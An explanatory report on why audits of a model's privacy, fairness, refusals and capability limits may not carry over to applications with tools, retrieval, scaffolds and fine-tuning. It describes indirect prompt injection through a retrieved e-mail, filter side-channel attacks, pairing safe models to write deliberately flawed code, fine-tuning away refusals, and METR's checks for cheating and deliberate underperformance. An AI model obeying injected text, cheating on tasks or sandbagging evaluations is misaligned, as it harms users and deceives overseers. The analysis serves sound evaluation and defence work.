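Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data. If two training sets differ in a single record, the probability of any training outcome under one set is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a tiny allowance δ. When ε is small, someone who studies the trained model can learn little about whether that record was included.

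The differential privacy guarantee provably carries over to applications. *DP-MIND* (2026), a paper on answering questions about private documents, states the theorem and credits it to Dwork and Roth. Any further computation on a differentially private result is equally private, provided it has no other access to the original data. Suppose an application gives some output exactly when the model gives one of a certain group of answers. The original bound already covers that group, so it also covers the application's output. If the application adds randomness, the bound still holds because the output probabilities are averages over such cases. The theorem allows any number of calls and any tools, so in this respect it requires much less than the reproduction condition.

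*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. Its ε is at most 2, and its δ is about one in ten billion. Leaving δ aside, nothing an application does with the model can change the odds that a given record was in the training data by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4. The developers also gave the model the beginnings of roughly a million training passages and did not detect it reproducing the rest of any of them. Training it this way made the model less capable. It scored 11.24 on the question-answering test TriviaQA, compared with 39.75 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of similar size.

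The guarantee is also narrower than a reader might expect from the word "private". It applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the developers count repeated sequences as separate units. In the worst case, their sampling could include one document seven times. By the general rule for groups of records, ε then rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is more than a million, so the bound is almost useless for that document. The guarantee also does not cover anything a builder puts into the model's input. If the IT-support company used this model, differential privacy would not protect the files that its assistant retrieves.

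An output filter can defeat the guarantee even for the training data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters that stop a system from repeating its training data word for word. Although such a filter only blocks outputs, it has to consult the training data, which violates the theorem's condition. Its decisions then show which texts are in the data. The researchers simulated such a filter on the GPT-Neo family of language models, put 1,000 secret keys that the models had never seen on the filter's list, and recovered about 90% of the keys. An audit of the models without the filter would have correctly found that they knew none of the keys.

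Processing data before training can have a similar effect. Debenedetti and colleagues removed near-duplicate images from a dataset, then trained image classifiers on the rest with differential privacy. In a test with 256 near-copies of one image, that image determined whether many others stayed in the dataset. The standard calculation gave an ε of 1, but the whole process had an ε of at least 7.5. The calculation was correct for the filtered data, but it did not cover the original dataset.

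### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Fairness findings carry over to applications much less reliably than differential privacy guarantees do. The main definition of fairness in *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) requires that people who are similar for a given purpose have similar chances of each result. Later processing preserves this property if it applies the same rule for everyone to the system's output and uses no other information about each person. Many applications use other information or combine several decisions, so they may not preserve it.

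Suppose a job advertiser and a grocery service compete for the only advertising space on a web page, and the grocery service wins if both bid. Two people are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser fairly bids on each of them 80% of the time. They differ greatly in their interest in groceries, so the grocery service fairly bids on the first person 90% of the time and on the second 10%. The job advertisement then reaches the first person 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8) and the second 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Dwork and Ilvento prove that, apart from trivial cases, any two tasks have some pair of fair procedures that becomes unfair when the two compete, however the system settles ties.

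Running a fair model twice can create a disparity between groups. Suppose a screening model passes each member of group B with a probability of 75%. In group A, it passes half the members every time and the other half 50% of the time. Both groups average 75%. An application that screens everyone twice and accepts anyone who passes at least once will accept 93.75% of group B but only 87.5% of group A. Dwork and Ilvento, who give this example, note that the individuals' chances have moved closer together. The application is still fair by their main definition, but an auditor who compares group averages would report a new disparity.

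Composition can also help. In Dwork and Ilvento's simple repair for the advertising problem, the platform picks one advertiser at random and runs only that advertiser's procedure. Each procedure stays fair, but the platform shows fewer advertisements. They conclude that tests of separate parts cannot safely establish that the whole system is fair or that it is unfair. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, by Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, examines a further complication in long processes, where people may drop out at any stage and later components receive only those who remain.

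### Six additions that break the reproduction condition

Most applications add more to the model than a fixed prompt and a simple filter. A builder can add six things that a user of the bare model may not be able to reproduce.

| Addition | Example in the IT-support assistant | What a user of the bare model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal documents and stored notes | The documents and notes |
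| Means of action | Tools for resetting accounts and running scripts | Permission to act on the company's systems |
| Attempts or computation | A loop that calls the model until a script works | The time and money for so many calls |
| Input from third parties | A supplier's e-mail in the archive of support tickets | A stranger's text in her own input |
| Other models | A small model that turns answers into scripts | Access to the other model |
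| Changed weights | Further training on old tickets | The model that the application actually calls |

Information, tools and extra attempts can let an application complete tasks that the model alone failed. Extra attempts are a less clear case, because a patient person could in principle make the same calls by hand, though an auditor with a fixed budget may not have done so. Third-party input, other models and changed weights also undermine the assumption that wrapping a model only restricts it, but in ways that have less to do with the model's ability.

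### Input from third parties

In a simple chat, the same person writes the input and receives the output, so a model-level audit in this format measures what people can get the model to do for them. Once an application fetches documents or reads e-mail, strangers can write part of the input too. If the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, the result is an indirect prompt injection. This can happen because the model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the fetched document as one long text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should obey.

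Suppose a supplier's e-mail is in the archive of support tickets. The assistant retrieves it while helping an employee, and a sentence in it leads the model to reset someone's account. Employees ask for the same reset every day, so it would already be on a list of everything the application can do. This reset is harmful because an outsider caused it. The restriction assumption is only about which outputs are possible, so it doesn't cover this kind of harm.

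The audit's 2% compliance rate doesn't cover this case either, because it measures how often the model complies when a user openly asks for something harmful, and the employee's request is innocent. To measure how often the model obeys instructions inside documents, an auditor would have to include such documents in the test.

Judging such a test takes more than one run, because an auditor may not be able to tell from the log of a single reset whether the e-mail or the employee caused it. Noninterference, one of the policies that Clarkson and Schneider analyse, requires that removing one group's commands not change what another group observes. An auditor can apply this idea by running the assistant with and without the outsider's text and comparing how often it calls each tool. Full noninterference would be too strict, because retrieved documents are supposed to affect the answer, but a company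 could reasonably require that they never affect which accounts the assistant resets.

A wrapper can also leak information about other users. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a security filter that stored a fingerprint of every user's query and rejected new queries that resembled old ones. They submitted 2,000 images and used the filter's rejections to identify, without error, the 1,000 that other users had already sent. A bare model has no such store, so its users cannot learn about one another in this way.

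### Other models

An application may use several models, and an audit of one covers only that model's outputs. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured the effect of adding a second model. They paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that often accepted them but lacked the skill to carry them out. The capable model received only harmless parts of a task, and the weaker model did the rest.

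In one experiment, models had to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw in each of 300 test cases. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model in the study, never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2.0% of cases when it worked in one step and 3.3% when it worked in stages. Together, the two models succeeded in 42.7%. Llama's small improvement from working in stages shows that dividing up the task accounts for very little of the combined gain.

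Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, which rarely refused and programmed better than Llama, succeeded in 25.3% of cases alone, 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus, and 24.3% with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Large gains therefore seem to require each model to supply what the other lacks. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* also cites evidence that running small models in sequence can worsen performance.

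The programming results depend on GPT-4, another language model, which judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. In a separate experiment with image generators, Jones and colleagues themselves judged the pictures, without knowing which system had made them. For one set of prohibited images, success rose from at most 2% with either model alone to 30% with both. All these models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. The researchers expected the problem to grow, because success tended to rise with the ability of both models.

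Throughout the programming experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote only ordinary, secure code. An auditor's claim that the model never writes deliberately flawed programs on request would have been true of every answer it gave, but would not have covered what the two models could produce together. In the study a malicious user combined the models, but a builder could create a similar pair by accident. If the IT-support company lets a small, poorly trained model turn the main model's answers into scripts, the main model's refusals do not limit what the small model writes.

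### Changed weights

The argument that wrapping a model only restricts what it can do assumes that the application uses the same weights as the audited model. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, changes those weights, so the application then calls a model that nobody audited. Compressing the model by storing its weights less precisely or deleting some of them has the same effect to a lesser degree.

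Refusals are vulnerable because developers also create them by training, and later training adjusts the same weights. Jones and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuning removed the refusal training of openly available models. That work shows that someone can remove refusals on purpose, but not how many would disappear if the IT-support company trained a current model on ordinary support tickets. The number might be small, but the company can't work it out from the audit's 2% and would have to repeat the test on the new weights.

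Further training can also weaken useful abilities, as *DCAS* found for coding agents on unfamiliar scaffolds. An audit's finding that a model can do something is therefore less reliable after such training too.

Differential privacy still protects the original training data after fine-tuning. If a builder fine-tunes VaultGemma on support tickets, the training starts from the finished weights and has no access to Google's original data. It therefore counts as further computation under the theorem, and the guarantee still covers the original data as long as none of it also appears in the tickets. The guarantee does not cover the tickets themselves.

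Differential privacy gives much less protection when developers use it only for fine-tuning, as *VaultGemma* warns some do. The model may already have memorised personal details during its initial training, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. A builder who reads that a model is "private" therefore needs to know whether that includes the initial training data.

### Effects that pass between components

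Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditing every component separately would still miss harms that develop as results pass from one component to the next, a process they call a cascade. They sort the changes that components make into five kinds: adding information or abilities, altering the model's behaviour, taking account of the individual user, restricting inputs or outputs, and changing how results look. Only the fourth kind fits the assumption that wrapping a model just restricts what it can do.

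The main example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside service reads the combined text and classifies it as a crisis. The chatbot's server then adds a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply suited to the apparent emergency. The employee's remark about a stressful moment has become a high-priority case with a formal report.

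An audit of the language model would show that it responded sensibly to its input. An audit of the whole chatbot might show that too many people end up in formal reports, but the cause would be hard to find, because different organisations may run the database, the classifier and the model, and each usually sees only its own part. Agents that choose their tools while they work make the problem harder, since the auditor may not know in advance which components will be used.

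Neumann and Singh give examples of cascades but do not measure how common these failures are. They recommend tracing how information changes as it moves through a system, in addition to auditing models. Dwork and Ilvento give the argument some mathematical support in the case of fairness by proving that fair components do not guarantee a fair system.

Some protections hold however the components interact. Suppose the account-reset tool checks every request and refuses any that exceed the logged-in employee's rights. If the check works, no run can include a reset beyond those rights, whatever the documents contain and whichever model made the request. This guarantee is a trace property, so removing behaviours cannot break it, nor can adding new ones as long as every reset has to go through the tool. An outsider's e-mail could still trigger a reset that the employee is entitled to make. The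 company can establish the guarantee only by examining the tool, because the model-level audit never tested it.

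## Does a limit on a model's capabilities still hold once it has tools and retrieval?

Auditors found that the model behind the IT-support assistant failed every long network-intrusion task. The company would like to take this result as a capability ceiling, a claim that the model cannot do more than a stated amount. The model's 92% score on certification questions supports a capability floor, a claim that it can do at least a stated amount. Floors are much easier to establish than ceilings, and giving a model tools and documents is more likely to overturn a ceiling than a floor.

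### Why tests prove floors more easily than ceilings

One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean only that the evaluators wrote a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has found the best a model can do. They conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

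The main example is CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the test (flaws that let a program write beyond the memory reserved for it). Other researchers then ran the same model in a new scaffold, Project Naptime. It exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and 100% with several attempts, so the original 5% was not an upper limit on what the model could do.

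Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from its input. If it fails a task because it lacks one of the skills required, it may pick up that skill from a manual or a worked example. Evaluators therefore can't safely conclude that a model will always fail at tasks that need a skill it lacks. Retrieval makes this problem worse, because its purpose is to put manuals and examples into the input.

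The argument is weaker for misuse by people. The relevant limit is then what attackers can get the model to do, and evaluators could establish it if they were consistently better than attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. Evaluators might, for instance, have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations don't meet that standard.

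A company with a single application has an easier problem in one respect. Its limit on the model's capabilities only has to hold for the configuration it is about to release, rather than for every scaffold anyone might build, and the company can find out what that configuration contains.

### How evaluators argue for a ceiling

Evaluators who need an upper limit on a model's capabilities try hard to elicit its best performance, so that a failure is better evidence that the model can't do the task. They also leave a margin between the result and the level that would worry them, to allow for techniques they missed, and state their assumptions so that readers can see where the argument could fail.

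*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute approaches elicitation. Its researchers try prompts that encourage planning, and they give the model tools such as a command line or internet access. They also generate several answers and pick the best, place the model in a scaffold, or have copies of it criticise one another. Their checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of their tuning. They look for egregious failures they can fix, and they record which techniques helped and which did not.

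UK AISI also uses these experiments to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill, specialist knowledge and computing power could achieve. A builder could likewise ask what its own engineers and users could achieve.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a ten-member international network, asks evaluators to document every change they make while tuning a test, why they made it and what effect it had. It also warns that elicitation can overfit, so that the tuned score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. The guidance leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents, although tools and loops are what an application is most likely to add.

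In November 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an unusually complete argument for a limit on the capabilities of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR examined whether six more months of development at OpenAI could produce models that speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or that acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people.

METR measured the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of 170 tasks, mostly in software, then fit a curve to the model's results. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for reasons the figure might be too low.

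| What METR changed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Nothing (main estimate) | 2 h 42 min |
| Left out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counted runs in which the model cheated as successes | About 3 h 50 min |
| Did both | About 5 h 15 min |
| Replaced its own scaffold with OpenAI's Codex | Under 1 h |

The last estimate is less exact because METR could not run Codex on the same set of tasks. METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. To check whether the tasks were hard enough to measure a better model, METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This hypothetical agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours, so the test could have measured a much higher score.

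To set the margin, METR estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had a similar model 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR rounded its bound up to 20 hours to cover other ways of extrapolating, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the model to pose either danger.

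To reach the 20-hour bound, a better scaffold would have had to raise the model's horizon to more than seven times the main estimate. Even when METR left out the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the upper end of the confidence interval was 17.4 hours.

The argument also depends on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not check and assumed were true. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that METR had received any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts and found none, but described this evidence as weak. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, though METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

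METR also assumed that benchmark results are a rough upper bound on real-world performance, because agents that solve hour-long coding problems have made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a party. This assumption may hold for most real work and still be false for a particular product. For example, a company that gives its assistant a map of the network makes network tasks easier than they were in a test without the map.

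Many audits don't attempt such an argument. UK AISI acknowledges in the appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may underestimate the ceiling of capabilities, because it often cannot fine-tune the models, does not use as much computation as it could, and does not always build special scaffolds. A company that treats a failure in such tests as a ceiling is making a claim that the evaluators did not.

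### How an application can exceed a tested ceiling

A limit found in an audit can stop holding when the application supplies what the model lacked in the test. Retrieval can supply missing knowledge. Suppose the IT-support model failed an intrusion task because it did not know which servers the target ran or which accounts could reach them. The company's own documents may contain both facts, and the assistant can retrieve them the same way it retrieves printer instructions.

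Retrieval can supply information a model lacks, but a model that lacks a skill will still fail unless the documents also teach that skill. UK AISI tested models on designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use. In one version of the test, the institute gave the model database keys for the sequences it needed. In a harder version, the model had to work out which sequences to look for. Models learned to find the sequences even without the keys, but they still struggled with the whole design because they failed to join the pieces in the right order.

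Tools can make up for missing skills. A language model that makes arithmetic errors can call a calculator, and one that misremembers the options of a command can run it and read the error message. An early example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates.

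Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a single scale. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement. They estimated a gain of more than 20 for Toolformer, since GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation and still scored lower. Web browsing had an estimated gain of more than 13 on a question-answering test, and an agent scaffold called LATS had one of more than 10 on a programming test. Most of the enhancements they reviewed had gains of more than 5.

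These figures are now only of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in each one. Several enhancements, including Toolformer, also changed the weights, so the gains do not measure the effect of tools alone. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to use tools. UK AISI's protocol still mentions gains comparable to 5 to 20 times more training computation, but that range is not a sound basis for setting a margin for a model released in 2026. The recommendation Davidson and colleagues drew from the figures is less outdated. They proposed a safety buffer, in which developers apply protections before a model reaches the capability level they consider dangerous.

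### Context management

Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold must decide what to keep. ARC Prize compared two ways to do this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

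In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue. This lets the model build on its earlier work. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The amount of reasoning seems to have mattered less than what the harness kept. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected a comparison that it and many others had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A month before Astra's release, OpenAI's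 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction tripled OpenAI's scores.

An auditor who used only the Standard harness and reported that Astra could not solve more than about two-thirds of ARC-AGI-3 would already have been wrong when the report came out. However, compaction does not always help. METR tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found signs that it did worse than METR's own, much more refined scaffold.

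### Repeated attempts

The earlier example, with a 5% chance of success and 30 tries, follows a general formula. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the same 5% and only 20 attempts, this is still about 64%.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A 5% success rate over 20 tasks could mean that the model has a 5% chance at each task, or that it always solves one task and never solves the other 19. With 20 attempts at each task, the expected share of tasks solved at least once would rise to 64% in the first case and stay at 5% in the second. An audit report should therefore give results for each task and each attempt.

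The application must also recognise a success when it has one. Suppose a scaffold keeps requesting scripts until one passes a check. Each script is correct with probability 5%, and the check passes every correct script but also 10% of the faulty ones. The chance that an accepted script is correct is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

More attempts will not improve this figure, because the scaffold stops at the first script that passes. Repetition is most useful when the result of each attempt shows whether it worked. For example, after running a script to reset an account, a user can see whether the account was reset. Unfortunately, many steps in a network intrusion are also easy to check, since an attacker can usually tell whether a password worked.

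A model that fails every attempt at a task in an audit may still succeed in an application that tries repeatedly. If the auditors made 100 independent attempts at one intrusion task and all failed, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is about 3%. An application that makes 20 attempts could then succeed at least once up to 45% of the time without contradicting the audit.

### Why studies disagree about scaffolds

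Project Naptime and ARC-AGI-3 are striking cases, and people report striking cases more often than dull ones. Systematic comparisons of scaffolds have given mixed results. Differences in performance tend to be largest when one scaffold lacks something the task needs, and much smaller when all the scaffolds are already good.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered his hypotheses and tested five models in three scaffolds. GAIA questions require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and action. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a plan and then carry it out. The table gives accuracy on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software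 fault ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus. Starace compares it to work by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of coding problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. But much of the Opus gap may come from differences in tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the gap for Opus was about 1 point.

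Scaffold effects remained in the identical-tool comparison, though. Haiku did about 26 points better with the rater than with the single plan, while Gemini did about 11 points better with the single plan.

The software fault ended 43 of the 258 Opus runs in the scaffold with a rater, and none in ReAct. If these runs count as failures, the gap falls from 28 points to 14. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs. A model that reasons before it acts may already do some of the planning that a scaffold provides, so the gaps might be smaller in ordinary use.

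A weak baseline can make a scaffold look more effective than it is. For its trends report, UK AISI compared the strongest models in a minimal ReAct scaffold with the best agents built for SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. That gap has since narrowed. UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark is nearly saturated, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up with new models.

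A new scaffold improves a model's results less when the baseline scaffold is already strong. In February 2026, METR reported tests comparing its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 beat the ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

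METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each product with a scaffold that already suited the model. The tasks also differed from the products' usual setting, where people check on Claude Code and Codex as they work. METR's tasks have no human user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. METR thinks that small changes to both products could make them moderately better at its tasks, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate advantage.

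*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, presented at ICML 2026) also found small differences in success. The study ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, success rates in any two harnesses differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. The confidence interval for every difference except the largest included zero. With so few tasks, however, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

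Their harnesses differed far more in token use, by a factor of up to 40 per solved task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found an even wider range of costs in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models on various tasks. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for a benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. These differences matter for capability limits because auditors and builders both have budgets. If an auditor's budget runs out halfway through a task, an application with a more economical scaffold may finish the task for the same sum.

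Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after controlling for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did. They describe their work as a first pass and caution that much of it depends on the choice of baseline. Most of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Each specialised scaffold also tends to appear on only one benchmark, which makes its effect hard to separate from the benchmark's.

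### Scaffolds and model rankings

The ranking of models on an audit's intrusion tasks may change with the scaffold, so a company that chooses the lowest-ranked model may not get the least capable intruder in its own product. In Starace's results on the harder questions, GPT-5.5 leads in ReAct, Opus in the scaffold with a rater, and Gemini in the one that plans first. Some of these leads are too small to be reliable, and GPT-5.5 would lead in two of the three scaffolds if the failed Opus runs counted against Opus.

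Gundlach and colleagues measured the same effect with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two scaffolds rank the models identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For two scaffolds on GAIA, τ was 0.17, which means that two models chosen at random would keep their order only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking stayed mostly the same.

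On CORE-Bench Hard, model rankings in one scaffold were negatively correlated with those in Claude Code, whereas Hardy and colleagues had estimated high agreement between scaffolds on the same benchmark. The conflict may come from the choice of scaffolds or from the small number of models, since the Claude Code runs used only Claude models. Starace also cites Ndzomga, who evaluated 33 scaffolds and found that changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. A company therefore cannot assume that a ranking will either hold or change unless it has results from a scaffold close to its own.

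### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. The company had not classified its earlier model o3 this way. OpenAI called the decision precautionary, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

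The tools may have raised the model's capabilities above the earlier limit, but OpenAI also trained a new model for the product, so the classification can't show how much each change contributed. Evaluators would need to test both the old and the new model, each with and without the tools. If o3 with the new tools did about as well as the product, the tools would account for most of the change. If the new model did nearly as well without the tools, the training would account for most of it. The tools and the training might also have helped only in combination.

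The case does support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI made a new decision about the whole configuration instead of assuming that its earlier model's lower classification would carry over to the new product.

### When an application inherits a ceiling

A limit on a model's capabilities, like any other finding that the model cannot do something, still holds for an application if the application uses the audited weights and gives the model no more help, such as tools or retrieval, than the auditors did. If the limit includes a margin, the application may give somewhat more help, but the auditors or the builder must state why they think the margin is large enough to cover the difference.

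The auditors' scaffold must also suit the model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in OpenAI's own product than in METR's scaffold, and Haiku did worse when it had to follow a single plan. Gundlach and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a model's maximum capability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Auditors should also read some of the failed runs, as METR did, to confirm that the model had working tools and used them.

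Barnett and Thiergart would object that a margin based on known techniques can't cover unknown ones. Their objection is strongest against a limit meant to hold for all future uses of a model, because nobody knows what scaffolds people will build. It is weaker for a fixed application, where the builder can test the actual configuration. But that limit holds only for the configuration tested, so the builder has to reconsider it after adding a tool or a new collection of documents.

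Suppose auditors tested the IT-support model with one general scaffold that included a command line, allowed it one attempt at each intrusion task and gave it no information about the target network. The assistant uses the same weights, and the auditors' command line was at least as powerful as its script tool. But the assistant can also read descriptions of the company's network and retry a script until it works. The auditors tested neither condition, so the capability limit they found does not carry over to the assistant.

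The company might still be able to judge from the failed runs how far the model was from succeeding. If the model never got past the second of 30 steps, and failed there for reasons unrelated to missing information, a network diagram and some retries would probably not be enough for it to complete the intrusion. If it got through 28 steps and then guessed the wrong server name, one retrieved page could be enough for it to succeed. The audit report records only that the model failed, so the company would have to ask the auditors for the logs.

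Otherwise, the company can rerun the test under the assistant's conditions or restrict the assistant to match the original test. To rerun the test, it would build a copy of its network, give the model the real documents and tools, and allow as many attempts as the product will. To restrict the assistant, it could remove network descriptions from the searchable documents and limit each script to one attempt. That limit would have to apply across conversations, because otherwise an employee could get another attempt by starting a new conversation.

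## If the model can do a task, can the application do it?

The IT-support model's 92% score on certification questions is evidence of the least the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence of what the assistant can do. An employee with an IT fault needs the assistant to diagnose it, find a fix and explain the fix so that she applies it correctly. The application can fail at any of these steps even if the model is capable of all three.

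### How an application loses an ability

The scaffold may shorten a long conversation to fit the model's input limit and drop the error message the employee pasted in at the start. Retrieval may fetch instructions for a system the company replaced last year. Either way, the model works from a worse input than it had in the exam, and the auditors could not measure how often this would happen.

A required output format can have the same effect. Builders often make a model choose from a fixed list so that other software can process the answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a test of this on an emergency asthma case. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right every time when they could answer freely, but at most 24% of the time when they had to pick an option. Two Claude models did no worse with multiple choice, and some smaller models did better. The test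 used only one case and 25 answers per condition, so it can't show how common the problem is.

The auditors may also have tested a different skill from the one the product needs. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models sort reports of patient-safety incidents, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both gave accurate verdicts, but GPT-5 almost never escalated ambiguous cases. An IT assistant with the same weakness would answer tickets it should pass to staff.

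Finished products can score below general models. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in which two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 62.6% and 61.3% on realistic healthcare conversations. Three general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%. Without knowing which model each product runs on, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rest of the product.

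Several small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose the assistant retrieves the right document 90% of the time, the employee supplies the necessary facts 80% of the time, the model then finds the right fix 92% of the time, and the employee applies it correctly 85% of the time. If each percentage applies to the cases that got through the earlier steps, the assistant solves

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 56%

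of the problems. A good assistant would recover some of these losses, for example by asking for a missing error message.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The medical trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed shows how much the user can matter. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

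The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

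Raman and colleagues divided the gap in naming a relevant condition into stages. Models given the full text of a scenario named one in 94.9% of cases, while participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The gap in choosing the right course of action was smaller, at 56.3% for the models alone and under 44.2% for participants who used them. The control group chose the right action about as often as participants who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

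Bean and colleagues also counted how often each model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap.

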